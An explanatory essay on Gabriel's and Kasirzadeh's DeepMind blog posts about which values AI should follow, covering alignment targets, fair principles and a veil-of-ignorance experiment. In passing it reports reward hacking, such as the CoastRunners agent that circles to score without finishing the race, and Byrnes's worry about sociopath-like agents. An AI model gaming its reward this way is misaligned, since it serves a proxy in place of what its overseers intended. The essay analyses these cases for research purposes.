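# Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's posts on value alignment for the DeepMind blog

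## The two posts and the question of which values AI should follow

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Part of the work is engineering a system that reliably does what its designers intend, but someone also has to decide which values the system should have, and engineering alone cannot settle that. Two posts on the blog of DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, address this question. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, wrote the first, and he wrote the second with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

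The first post, Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), appeared on 13 January. In it, Gabriel proposed that AI should follow principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair, and that nobody should build one moral theory into it as the true one. The post is a short summary of Gabriel's long paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which was already circulating that month. *Minds and Machines* received the manuscript in February and published the article online on 1 October. Between the post and the article's publication, Gabriel gave a long interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), to Lucas Perry, who hosted a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He told Perry that he had written to show machine learning researchers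 that the choice of values raises questions worth their attention, and to show moral and political philosophers that AI was worth theirs.

The second post is dated 6 September 2022. By then conversational agents, AI systems that talk with people in ordinary language, had become a main product of AI research, and most work on aligning them aimed to reduce harms such as toxic or false statements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with AI*, asked instead what good conversation with such an agent would look like, and argued that the norms differ between science, political debate and storytelling. The post is subtitled "building better language models", while the paper it summarises is subtitled "aligning language models with human values", which can confuse readers looking for the source. Between the two posts, Gabriel had also returned to the general problem of value alignment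 in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021), a chapter for a handbook of digital ethics.

### The technical part and the normative part

Gabriel divides alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. As an example of failure, he cites chatbots that began to promote abusive content once the public could talk to them freely. More powerful agents bring further difficulties. They may engage in reward hacking, finding ingenious ways to score well that their designers never intended, and people may struggle to judge the work of systems whose abilities exceed their own.

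The normative part of value alignment is the question of which values or principles, if any, it would be right to encode in AI. A minimalist answer is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and try to avoid unsafe outcomes. A maximalist answer is to look for the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. Gabriel thinks minimalism is a sound starting point, since a powerful system that optimised for almost any single measure could harm people. He doubts that it is enough, because a system might be safe and reliable but still be far from what people want. Other philosophers, including Dale and Saad in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the subject the same way.

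The division suggests a convenient plan in which engineers could first build a system able to take on any set of values, and the rest of the world could choose the values afterwards. Gabriel calls the belief behind this plan the "simple thesis" and says its adherents sometimes infer from it that the philosophy can wait. He first claims in his paper that the thesis may well be false, given how people build AI.

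### Why the method of building may limit the values

The argument concerns reinforcement learning, which Gabriel took to be an especially promising route to more advanced AI. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number in return, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. A cleaning robot might get 1 point for each piece of litter it picks up and lose 10 for each vase it breaks. Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour with the largest expected total reward over successive steps. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook Gabriel quotes, call this total the agent's "sole objective".

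Act utilitarianism has the same structure. As Gabriel describes it, the theory holds that the right action is the one that will bring about the most happiness among all beings able to feel. Both the utilitarian and the agent add up a quantity, happiness or reward, over time and under uncertainty, and pick the action with the highest expected total. Gabriel concludes that it will probably be easier to align reward-maximising agents with theories of this form than with others. He quotes Heather Roff on the likeness, but she goes further than he does. In *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), she holds that reinforcement learning "smuggles in" a brute, pleasure-based act utilitarianism. That seems too strong. A utilitarian gives equal weight to everybody's happiness, whereas the agent maximises only its own reward, which may stand for litter or for points in a game. Both do maximise a quantity, which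 is all Gabriel's argument requires.

Other moral ideas fit less well with an agent that maximizes a score. Some theories require only that people have enough of certain goods, an approach philosophers call satisficing, but such an agent has no natural stopping point at "enough". Gabriel mentions one attempt to provide one, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. They designed "quantilizers", agents that may be indifferent between the outcomes in a top tier and so need not seek the best one.

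Rights are harder still, because a right marks out things that nobody may do to a person, even when doing them would bring a larger total benefit to others. If designers subtract 100 points whenever the agent violates a right, an agent that expects to gain 150 points from the violation will go ahead. If they make the penalty infinite, the agent must avoid every action with the slightest chance of a violation, which leaves it able to do very little. They can instead treat the right as a fixed limit within which the agent maximises reward. Gabriel regards this method, constrained optimisation, as perhaps the most promising, but notes that designers must specify the limits completely in advance and that the trained agent tends to respect them only approximately.

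Under Kantian theories, an agent asks whether everyone could act on its principle, while under contractualist theories it asks whether others could reasonably reject that principle. Either way, the agent must understand what a reason is and apply a hypothetical test to reasons. In 2020, most artificial agents were far from able to do this.

Gabriel concludes cautiously that it "seems possible" that the methods used to build agents influence which values people can encode in them. He keeps the simple thesis as an aspiration, because a technology open to many moral outlooks would be good, and argues that researchers would have to design for that openness. He was more cautious in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he called much of the matching between methods and moral theories conjecture, since nobody had really tried to build a full utilitarian or Kantian agent.

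Perry raised a good objection to Gabriel's view. He said that human consequentialists rely on rules and virtues because working out how every act affects total happiness is impossibly difficult, and that an agent trained to maximise happiness might likewise adopt rights and virtues as aids to its goal. Gabriel found this interesting but doubted that it would produce a rights-based morality. He thought most moral philosophers hold that things like human dignity have to matter in themselves, and that a theory which values them only as means to happiness does not protect them adequately.

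A second objection comes from engineering. A reward function can score an agent's whole course of conduct as well as its results, so designers could in principle write one that rewards keeping promises whatever the consequences. This refutes any claim that reinforcement learners can only be utilitarians, but it is a weaker objection to Gabriel's claim, which was about what is easier. Getting an agent to learn from such a reward what a promise is, well enough to keep one in an unfamiliar situation, is harder than writing the reward.

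### Why learning from people does not settle the matter

If moral principles are hard to write down, an agent might learn them from examples. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designers show the system how people behave instead of specifying a reward function. The system then infers a reward function that would make this behaviour the best available.

Gabriel considers several versions of the idea. An agent could learn good conduct by imitating a moral expert, as an apprentice would. It could infer values from records of what very large numbers of people do. Or researchers could place many agents in a simulated society, keep those that behave most morally, and breed further agents from them, as in evolutionary computing. These methods are attractive because nobody has to define goodness beforehand. They could be most useful for virtue ethics, which holds that right action depends on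 character and context in ways that no formula captures.

Yet each version still requires people to answer the normative question. Someone has to choose the moral expert who teaches the apprentice. For the system that learns from mass behaviour, someone has to decide whether the data should include the conduct of sociopaths and fanatics. The simulated society needs a standard for judging one agent more moral than another. Gabriel sums this up in the 2020 post by saying that once a system learns its reward from human behaviour or feedback, the question becomes which data or feedback to use and how to justify the choice.

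An old philosophical point, usually credited to David Hume, underlies these practical questions: we cannot work out how things ought to be solely from a description of how they are. A perfect record of human conduct would include human mistakes. Gabriel told the Future of Life Institute that even if a survey found that the whole world agreed on a moral belief, one could still ask whether the belief was right. He thought history might well contain such agreements that turned out to be wrong. But he considered studies of what people believe valuable material for moral thinking, and he found it hard to say where else such thinking would begin.

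This half of the argument seems stronger than the half about utilitarianism because it does not depend on how any learning method works.

### How alignment researchers received the paper

The paper soon reached the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and LessWrong, the larger site connected with it. Rohin Shah summarised it there in February 2020, in the Alignment Newsletter's *The normative questions we should be asking for AI*. He was glad to see "big-picture thought" about alignment from DeepMind, and he reported Gabriel's claim that the two parts of the problem are interrelated without disputing it. He explained that his newsletter covered the technical part more because more people worked on it and because he thought it more urgent, a position he called controversial.

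There is a reasonable case for that order of work. A system that only carries out a particular task as its user meant it needs no definition of the good. A slightly wrong idea of human values would do limited damage in such a system, but could be disastrous in one that reshapes the world to fit that idea. Law, markets and public pressure would still determine which tasks AI is given, as they do with other technologies. But this does not show that the technical part is independent of the normative one. If Gabriel is right, the engineers who go first will settle some of the moral question before anyone else takes it up.

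The same issue of the newsletter carried a technical argument that supports him. Matthew Barnett had considered an agent trained on an objective that already captures human values. The training examples cover only some situations, and many different objectives fit them equally well, so the agent must extend what it has learned to new cases in the "correct" way. Barnett argued that what counts as correct depends on human values. Shah agreed that the agent needs some extra information, but suggested that it might be something more limited than values, such as a disposition to accept correction from people.

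Readers on LessWrong were more divided. A user called MichaelA wrote the fullest response, *[Article review] Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He recommended the paper, though he expected specialists to find much of it familiar, and he thought its later argument from moral disagreement moved too fast and with too much confidence. The reader who had first posted the abstract said it was too early to ask how to combine different people's values when nobody yet knows how to specify or find human values at all. Another complained that the challenge of making a powerful AI beneficial overshadows the task of "dividing up the post-singularity pie", meaning the wealth that such an AI might create, but allowed that the paper would still be useful if the first problem were merely the larger one. A further comment compared the work to buying a pizza cutter for a pizza that never arrives.

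These comments are about how to share the benefits of AI and how to reconcile people's values. They barely address the argument against the simple thesis. That argument is about how AI is built (in the commenter's image, how the pizza is made), and it would matter most to people who think technical work should come first.

Shah's view of what is urgent has since shifted somewhat. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that if AI began to improve very rapidly, he expected safety research largely to keep pace and governance to fall behind. Speeding up governance was among the problems he would choose to work on if he had to change careers. Governance is broader than the choice of values, but it is also outside the technical part.

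### From reinforcement learners to language models

Gabriel wrote about agents that learn by trial and error from a reward. The systems in the 2022 post are large language models, which instead begin by learning to predict text from a huge amount of human writing. Developers then commonly adjust them with feedback, for example by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model to produce the kind they prefer.

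The argument about learning from people applies almost unchanged to this procedure. Somebody chooses the writing, which records what people have said, including their errors and cruelties, and the feedback, which comes from particular people following particular instructions.

The argument about moral theories needs more revision. Gabriel observed in 2020 that to weigh reasons, an agent would seem to need an advanced grasp of natural language and the ability to take another's point of view. Language models have made much progress on the first, and people can now give a model a principle in plain words and have it discuss how the principle applies. Kantian and contractualist ideas are therefore closer to what the technology can do than they were. But a model that can discuss a right may not reliably respect it, and it is still difficult to guarantee that it will.

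Feedback training also leans morally towards satisfying preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Gabriel's paper among years of criticism of aligning AI with preferences, and concludes that the dominant practice had not yet taken the debate into account. If so, the way AI is built still favours some values over others, as Gabriel suspected, even if the favoured theory is no longer quite the one he named.

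The simple thesis also persists. In 2025 Sutton, the textbook author, and David Silver of DeepMind published an essay, "The Era of Experience", about agents that would learn mainly from their own experience and less from human data. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of such agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He objected to their plan to make the agents steerable towards "arbitrary user-desired behaviours", which is close to the simple thesis. Byrnes expects the plan to produce something like a human sociopath, cooperative while cooperation benefits it and indifferent to whether people live or die. He doubts that the method would instil any decent values at all, whereas Gabriel feared that it would suit some moral theories better than others. Both objections apply more to language models the more developers train them by trial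 and error on long tasks, because that training brings them closer to the kind of agent Gabriel had in mind in 2020.

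## January 2020: fair principles instead of one true moral theory

People who say that AI should be "aligned" may have different aims in mind. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about giving machines the purpose "which we really desire". The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference, refer to human values, and Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in 2018 about the user's intentions. Gabriel contrasts these phrases in his paper to show that desires, values and intentions are different things. He then compares six possible targets of alignment, mostly for the simple case of one person and one agent.

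### Six possible targets

The simplest target is **instructions**, so the agent does what its user tells it to do. But the agent may take them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. Gabriel's modern example is an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent found that it could score highly by going in circles, and it never finished the race. Designers find it very hard to specify a broad objective that covers everything they care about, so in practice the agent pursues a stand-in.

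An agent aligned with **expressed intentions** does what the user means. If asked to fetch a coffee, it would know not to wreck the kitchen. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to put a lot of effort into this kind of alignment, which he says may require a complete model of human language, culture and institutions. But intentions are usually incomplete, and a system that works faster than its user can follow will face choices the user never thought about. Some intentions also refer to values. If someone asks for "what is best for everyone", the agent needs some idea of what is best. Users can also intend something foolish or cruel.

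Revealed preferences could fill some of the gaps. The agent watches what a person chooses, infers what they want, and helps them get it, even where they have given no instruction. This inference is shaky because many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell call degeneracy. In the extreme case, a function that scores every outcome as zero fits any behaviour. To narrow the field, the agent has to assume something about how rational the person is. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. Behaviour also gives little evidence of what people want in emergencies, because they rarely face them.

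Gabriel's moral objections to this target are more serious. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they give too much weight to the short term. They have preferences about how others should live, including about other people's sexuality, and some preferences are malicious. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had little opportunity or hope and so reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others would. An AI that gave them only what they seem to want would be acting on preferences that discrimination had shaped.

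An agent aligned with **informed preferences** does what the user would want if they were rational and had the facts. This removes mistakes caused by bad information or bad reasoning, but someone has to design the correction, and it doesn't rule out cruel preferences. On David Hume's view, a person can know everything, reason perfectly about means, and still want to hurt someone. Other philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that reason also judges ends. They would call it irrational to give up one's health and friendships to count blades of grass. Gabriel does not reject this view, but he would prefer a less disputed target, because philosophers disagree about whether reason can judge ends and, if so, which ends it supports.

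That leads him to **interests**, where the agent does what is objectively best for the user. Most accounts of well-being include health, security, education, autonomy and relationships, and Gabriel thinks people disagree much less about this list than about rationality. Such an agent would not help its user to self-harm, and would be less likely to harm others. He regards "do not act against human interests" as a rough boundary for acceptable AI. But serving interests is still not enough, because stealing may be in someone's interest without their having a right to steal. Gabriel also holds that punishing an innocent scapegoat to avert violence could be wrong even if it served a society's collective interest. The target also leaves open whether future people and animals count, and how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

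The last target is **values**, meaning that the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel argues that designers don't first need to settle whether moral facts exist, since in practice they can only align an AI with beliefs about value. This target is attractive because a moral principle can take the other targets into account. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else, so it combines the user's direction with a limit that protects other people. Gabriel recommends this principle-based approach, but people must first choose the principles, and whoever chooses them needs the right to do so. An AI could prioritize the worst-off, try to embody virtues such as compassion, or put human relationships first, as in the *Ubuntu* tradition of sub-Saharan Africa.

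Gabriel's blog post gives a shorter list. He includes King Midas and touches on intentions when he asks that agents grasp the "real meaning" of instructions. He gives the main faults of preferences, then recommends attention to interests and values. He leaves out informed preferences, CoastRunners and the scapegoat. The scapegoat is the most important omission because it shows how an AI that promoted everybody's interests could still wrong somebody.

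The differences matter even for simple products. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Gabriel described a system that recommends films. If it served a viewer's immediate preferences, it might offer endless light entertainment. If it served the person the viewer would like to be, it might include some art-house films. If it served the viewer's interests, it might suggest cookery programmes, and if it were morally aligned, it might recommend something about factory farming.

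### An example: the bet

A made-up case, not one of Gabriel's, shows how far the targets can diverge when more is at stake. A man with a gambling problem has £200 in his betting account and £900 in the bank for rent on the flat he shares with his young daughter. Last month he told his AI assistant that he wanted to stop gambling. Tonight he types, "Put everything I've got on Kestrel in the 8.30."

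| Target | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Bets all £1,100, including the rent. |
| Expressed intentions | Works out that he means the betting account, and bets £200. |
| Revealed preferences | Bets £200, because he bets most evenings, and perhaps suggests another race afterwards. |
| Informed preferences | Probably does not bet, since he wants to stop when he is thinking clearly. If he would still choose the thrill with all the facts in front of him, it places the bet. |
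| Interests | Declines and offers to help him block his account, whatever he would choose with the facts in front of him. |
| Values | Follows whichever principles its designers have given it. |

Some of these answers are less certain than they seem. His betting record is equally consistent with enjoying gambling and with wanting to stop but repeatedly failing, so the assistant could read his revealed preferences either way. A refusal would also harm his interests, because autonomy is one of them.

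As for values, the harm principle would probably let him bet the £200 but not the rent money, because losing the rent money would hurt his daughter. A principle against all gambling, which some religious people hold, would stop both bets. A third might give weight to what he said last month and have the assistant wait a day, until after the race. Thoughtful people could hold any of these views.

### The argument from disagreement

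Gabriel argues against trying to align AI by finding the true moral theory and encoding it. He first considers existing theories. Each of the main candidates in Western philosophy either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known situation or leaves a good deal undecided, and he thinks it very unlikely that any one of them is the whole truth. Some writers hope that long reflection, perhaps with help from AI, will produce a better theory. Gabriel is agnostic about that.

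Even if someone did find the true theory, they would still have to convince everyone else, and Gabriel doubts that they could. He relies on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people who reason freely and well still disagree about what is valuable. Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Gabriel added in the Future of Life Institute interview that if some moral arguments persuaded people by reason alone, we should be able to point to them, and that moral progress has taken much more than giving reasons.

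Designers who encoded the theory anyway would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel thinks this could become a form of domination when the technology is powerful. Assigning a probability to each moral theory and picking the option that does best on balance, as some philosophers propose, would not solve the problem. Other people will reasonably assign different probabilities, so the designers would still be imposing their own.

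Gabriel concludes that we should instead ask whether there is a fair way to decide which principles AI should follow, even while people disagree about morality. The principles need only cover AI, and people can accept them for different reasons. He looks for such principles in an overlapping consensus of moral beliefs, in choices made behind a "veil of ignorance", and in voting and other methods from social choice theory.

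This argument depends less on the low opinion of existing theories than on the claim that it would be wrong to impose even a true morality. Perry challenged that claim directly by imagining a vastly wiser being that understood well-being far better than humans do and told them how to live, as a parent tells a child. He said he would probably submit. Gabriel replied that consent would be decisive. If Perry refused and the being went ahead for his own good, it would still lack political legitimacy, because human autonomy matters in its own right. Gabriel softened his position by conceding that if an argument could persuade everybody, the people who had it could take it through the political process and win.

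This is why the paper's conclusion calls the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical". Gabriel took the phrase from the title of a 1985 article by Rawls, who wanted a society's shared idea of justice to be as independent as possible of disputed religious and philosophical doctrines. "Political" here means that the justification for a principle should rest on what people who disagree can all accept. Gabriel does not deny that there are moral truths, and he told Perry that his proposal should appeal to people whether or not they believe in them. One practical reason he gave for the proposal comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who observed that groups of decent people fight because each has a different common-sense morality.

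### Does fairness escape the disagreement?

The approach starts from the belief that people are free and equal, which not everyone shares. Someone who believes in a natural hierarchy of castes or sexes has little reason to accept a procedure that gives everyone equal standing. Gabriel admitted this to the Future of Life Institute, saying that the pluralism rests on "a value claim" that people have a right to freedom from domination so long as they are prepared not to dominate others. He called the difficulty fundamental and left it for further work.

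People who accept equality may still disagree about what is fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that takes up Gabriel's approach, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If an AI system helped to allocate donated kidneys, patients who need a kidney would, on Broome's view, have a stronger claim than people who do not. Giving every citizen an equal vote on the system's principles might fail to respect that claim.

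So Gabriel's proposal has moral premises of its own, and "political not metaphysical" cannot mean neutral. But it requires people to accept much less than a complete moral theory would. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both believe in equal standing, each for their own reasons, but the Catholic cannot accept utilitarianism without giving up much of Catholicism.

A related worry is who counts as reasonable. Gabriel wants the process to include "the reasoned opinions of all who are willing to cooperate in this venture". If being reasonable just means accepting equal terms of cooperation, it is no surprise that reasonable people can agree on them, and everyone else still has principles imposed on them. Gabriel accepted this consequence for fundamentalists who want to dominate others, but Perry had asked about religious people who think nobody should build advanced AI because doing so is playing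 God. Such people might be willing to live with others as equals, so Gabriel's test gives no ground for excluding them. But principles about how AI should behave do not answer their objection to building it. The paper's closest answer is a remark at the end that the development of AI is not inevitable and that technologists face choices about what to build.

Finally, a widely accepted principle could be wrong, as Gabriel's point about mistaken agreement implies, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. In the interview he gave the example of the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people decided online whom a self-driving car should hit. Nearly everyone wanted to spare the larger number of people. But he recalled that people in many parts of the world also thought the lives of the rich mattered more than those of the poor, and he thought it would be deeply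 problematic to build that view into AI. He proposes that people debate the principles in public, offer each other reasons, and revise them in small steps under democratic control.

This is the proposal's weakest point. If designers leave out the preference for the rich before the public has changed its mind, they are relying on some standard other than what people accept. If they wait, the AI acts on the prejudice in the meantime. Gabriel can reply that he wants principles people endorse after fair deliberation, not raw survey answers. That is a good reply, but it depends on whether deliberation corrects such errors, which is an empirical question. The plan to encode one theory has this problem to a greater degree, because a small group could be just as wrong and fewer people could correct it.

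### From one user to everyone affected

Most of the six targets concern a single user, but an assistant that writes, books and negotiates for someone affects other people all the time. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report with Gabriel as lead author, started from this problem and described alignment as balancing the preferences, goals and needs of several parties. Principles could define how far each party's claims extend, but someone has to choose them. The report repeated the answer from 2020, that the principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation and that people should actively endorse them. It expressed only the hope that fairer and more participatory processes would follow.

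A year later, in *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) used the argument to criticize two popular accounts of alignment: that an AI should follow human intentions, and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless", a formula researchers at Anthropic put forward in 2021. They find both incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance to systems that work in many domains and deal with several parties. They also think both rest on the wrong kind of justification, since neither gives proper weight to the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect.

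Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to draft an eviction notice. Requiring the assistant to be "harmless" does not settle whether a lawful eviction is a harm, or how to weigh the tenant's claims against the landlord's. If the tenant asks why the assistant helped, the tenant has little reason to accept "because the landlord wanted it to" as a justification. In 2020 Gabriel's main complaint about intentions was that they can be foolish or wicked, but the newer complaint applies even when the landlord's intentions are decent.

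*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of current practice. It calls "helpfulness, honesty, and harmlessness" a reductionist proxy for socially desirable behaviour, and finds that few alignment techniques allow meaningful public participation. The fair processes that Gabriel and Keeling want therefore mostly do not exist yet.

Principles chosen by a fair process would still have to be applied to particular cases. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles do not settle how to do this, so an AI that follows them must also exercise judgment. In the betting case, everyone might agree on the harm principle and still dispute whether it covers the £200, which the man could have spent on his daughter. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, would therefore focus less on how people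 take part in training AI and more on how AI is held accountable to those it affects. They take unelected officials, such as public health officers, as their model. They suggest that people mostly accept these officers' decisions because elected bodies oversee them indirectly and because the officers can give reasons that others can contest.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and treats alignment as a problem of governance. LaCroix borrows from economics the idea of a principal who delegates a task to an agent, and identifies three ways this can go wrong. The agent may have the wrong objective, the principal may be unable to see what the agent is doing, or there may be several principals who want different things. Predictive policing has all three problems. Its stated aim is to reduce crime, but the systems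 learn from arrest records, which measure police activity better than crime. Districts with a history of heavy policing then look dangerous and get more police, who make more arrests. The residents are harmed and have the least power to correct the system.

Gabriel divides alignment into a technical and a normative part, and LaCroix objects that both concern only the objective. LaCroix also thinks the division suggests that there are "correct" values to find and that alignment will follow once designers encode them. That is unfair to Gabriel, who spent much of his paper arguing that the task is not to find the correct moral theory. LaCroix's criticism of fair processes is better. LaCroix accepts that they can reduce conflict over whose values count, but points out that a system may still pursue a bad proxy for the agreed goal, and that the people affected may have no way to find out. Participants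 with more power and expertise will also have more influence in any real institution. LaCroix would rather ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve that.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) open *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* with the more basic question of whether AI systems can be aligned with human values at all. They report the philosopher Marcus Arvan's argument that reliable alignment is provably impossible, partly because any finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many "misaligned" functions. That is a reason to distrust guarantees, but people face the same problem whenever they learn from examples, and they often learn well enough.

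Smart and colleagues surveyed what alignment researchers mean by values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cite them, and read 94 closely. Most of the 94 do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead, so much of the field had settled on something close to the target that Gabriel criticised most fully in 2020. The choice of papers partly explains the reliance on preferences, since three of the four starting papers are about training AI on human feedback, and work that cites them will naturally be about preferences. It does not explain why so few papers define values, because Smart and colleagues had already discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

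## Three ways to find fair principles, and the 2023 experiment on one of them

In the 2020 post, Gabriel described three ways of finding fair principles: overlapping consensus, the veil of ignorance and social choice. He called them tentative and thought they could be combined.

### Principles that people already share

An overlapping consensus is agreement on shared principles by people who accept them for different reasons. People could look for one within a single society. In the United States, for example, critics say that algorithms used to recommend whether to parole prisoners depart from ideas of fairness basic to the country's criminal justice system. Gabriel thinks this approach works only up to a point. A society may widely support an oppressive practice, and governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Greene's point about decent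 groups that fight also applies between societies. And AI may be hard to divide up by country, much as the internet's basic protocols still matter everywhere despite governments' efforts to localise it.

He therefore looks for a global consensus, and human rights are his best candidate. Most people agree that individuals deserve some protection from physical violence, and perhaps also food, shelter, health care and education. Some believe this because they hold human life sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have proved a good way to promote welfare. Thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended human rights. Human rights law has also had some success in curbing state violence.

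The difficulty is deciding which rights to use. Negative rights, which impose duties not to harm people, have wide support but give little guidance. For example, an AI system that schedules hospital operations cannot use a right against violence to decide which patient to book first. A positive right to health care gives the designers more guidance, but positive rights have much less support around the world. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an artificial agent. The philosopher Henry Shue regards them as guarantees against "standard threats", which change over time. If digital technology creates new standard threats, people may need protections they have never claimed before.

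Gabriel also considers the many codes of AI ethics written by companies, governments and other bodies. Anna Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 of them in 2019 and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility, and privacy. But the codes differed substantially on what the principles mean, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. For example, one person who wants "fair" AI may mean only that it should not be biased, while another may mean that its profits should be shared. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt objected that terms like "human dignity" are too vague to guide action, and that agreement on them hides deep political disagreement. The largest share of the codes came from private industry, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

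Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to talk of a consensus. Human rights and ethics codes share a problem, since people agree most readily on wording that leaves the most questions open. Limited agreement can still rule some things out, and a ban on AI that helps to torture people would be worth having, but it could not settle most of the decisions an assistant has to make in a day.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

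Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves, so the principles should be fair.

The choosers need to know what kind of AI they are regulating before they can use this device. It might be a personal assistant, a product that a company runs for profit, or part of a public service such as education or welfare. Gabriel expects them to choose different principles in each case, but thinks a few would recur. They would want AI to be safe, since any of them could be the victim of an accident, and they would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want human control, because each would still know they had a life of their own to lead. And since any of them might turn out to be poor, they might oppose large gaps between those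 who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off. If applied globally, it would mean that no AI counted as aligned until it had benefited the world's poorest people.

The strong version is disputed. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever was worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest overall return. Suppose four farmers have fields that yield 2, 4, 10 and 14 sacks of grain. A machine can add 3 sacks to each of the two poorest fields, giving 5, 7, 10 and 14, or 8 sacks to each of the two richest, giving 2, 4, 18 and 22. A farmer with an equal chance of getting any field can expect an average of 9 sacks under the first plan and 11.5 under the second, but the worst field yields 5 under the first and only 2 under the second. Rawls would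 expect the farmer to choose the first plan, and Harsanyi the second.

### The tree-harvesting experiment

A DeepMind team that included Gabriel put a choice like this to real people. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people online for five studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Gabriel and McKee (2023) presented the results in *How can we build human values into AI?* on the DeepMind blog the day the paper came out.

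Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields, some dense and some sparse, and earned a bonus for each tree. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies the participants believed they were human. The participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when it harvested trees for the group. Under the maximising principle, the assistant would "collect as many trees as possible", so it worked mainly in the dense fields. Under the prioritising principle, it helped the most disadvantaged players. Half the participants knew which field they had when they chose, while the rest chose behind the veil and found out only afterwards.

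| Study | What was different | Recruited | Odds ratio for choosing the prioritising principle, veil against no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, described in words and charts | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Same as study 1, with more people | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants moved a figure around and harvested in real time | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
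| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing the prioritising principle were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, if 40% of the people who knew their field had chosen that principle, about 63% of those behind the veil would have. The very high odds ratio in study 1 is also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

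Gabriel and McKee wrote on the blog that the pattern appeared in all five variations, but it did not appear in study 5. Participants in that study still saw bar charts of what each principle would do, but they did not read that one principle helped "the players who are most disadvantaged". The study was small and could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that the veil's effect depends partly on how the options are described, which matters to anyone who would use it to choose principles for a real system.

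Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works by making people think about fairness. The obvious alternative is that people were protecting themselves against getting a bad field. When asked to explain their choice, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often in four of the five studies. In study 1, these mentions accounted for about 51% of the variation in what people behind the veil chose, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5% and their politics for even less. This comparison favours fairness too much, because someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair. The explanation nearly restates the choice, whereas the risk measure came from a separate questionnaire. Study 4 is also hard to explain by fairness, because the veil still moved people towards the prioritising principle even though nobody can be unfair to a bot. Fairness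 and self-protection probably both influenced people's choices.

After the harvest, the experimenters gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Among people who had gained from their first choice and would now lose by it, those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to repeat their choice in studies 1 to 3, but studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference. In study 2, choosing behind the veil made people more likely to repeat their choice only if they had chosen the prioritising principle. Of these people, 66% stood by it if they had chosen behind the veil and 30% if they had known their field. For the maximising principle, the figures were 29% and 33%.

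Part of the gap between 66% and 30% may come from who was in each group. People who knew they had a sparse field could choose the prioritising principle just to get the help, and would naturally abandon it when they moved to a dense field. Nobody behind the veil could choose it for that reason, so the informed group may have contained more selfish choosers to begin with, and the veil may not have strengthened anyone's commitment. The extra round was also hypothetical, so people did not have to give up any trees to stand by their principle.

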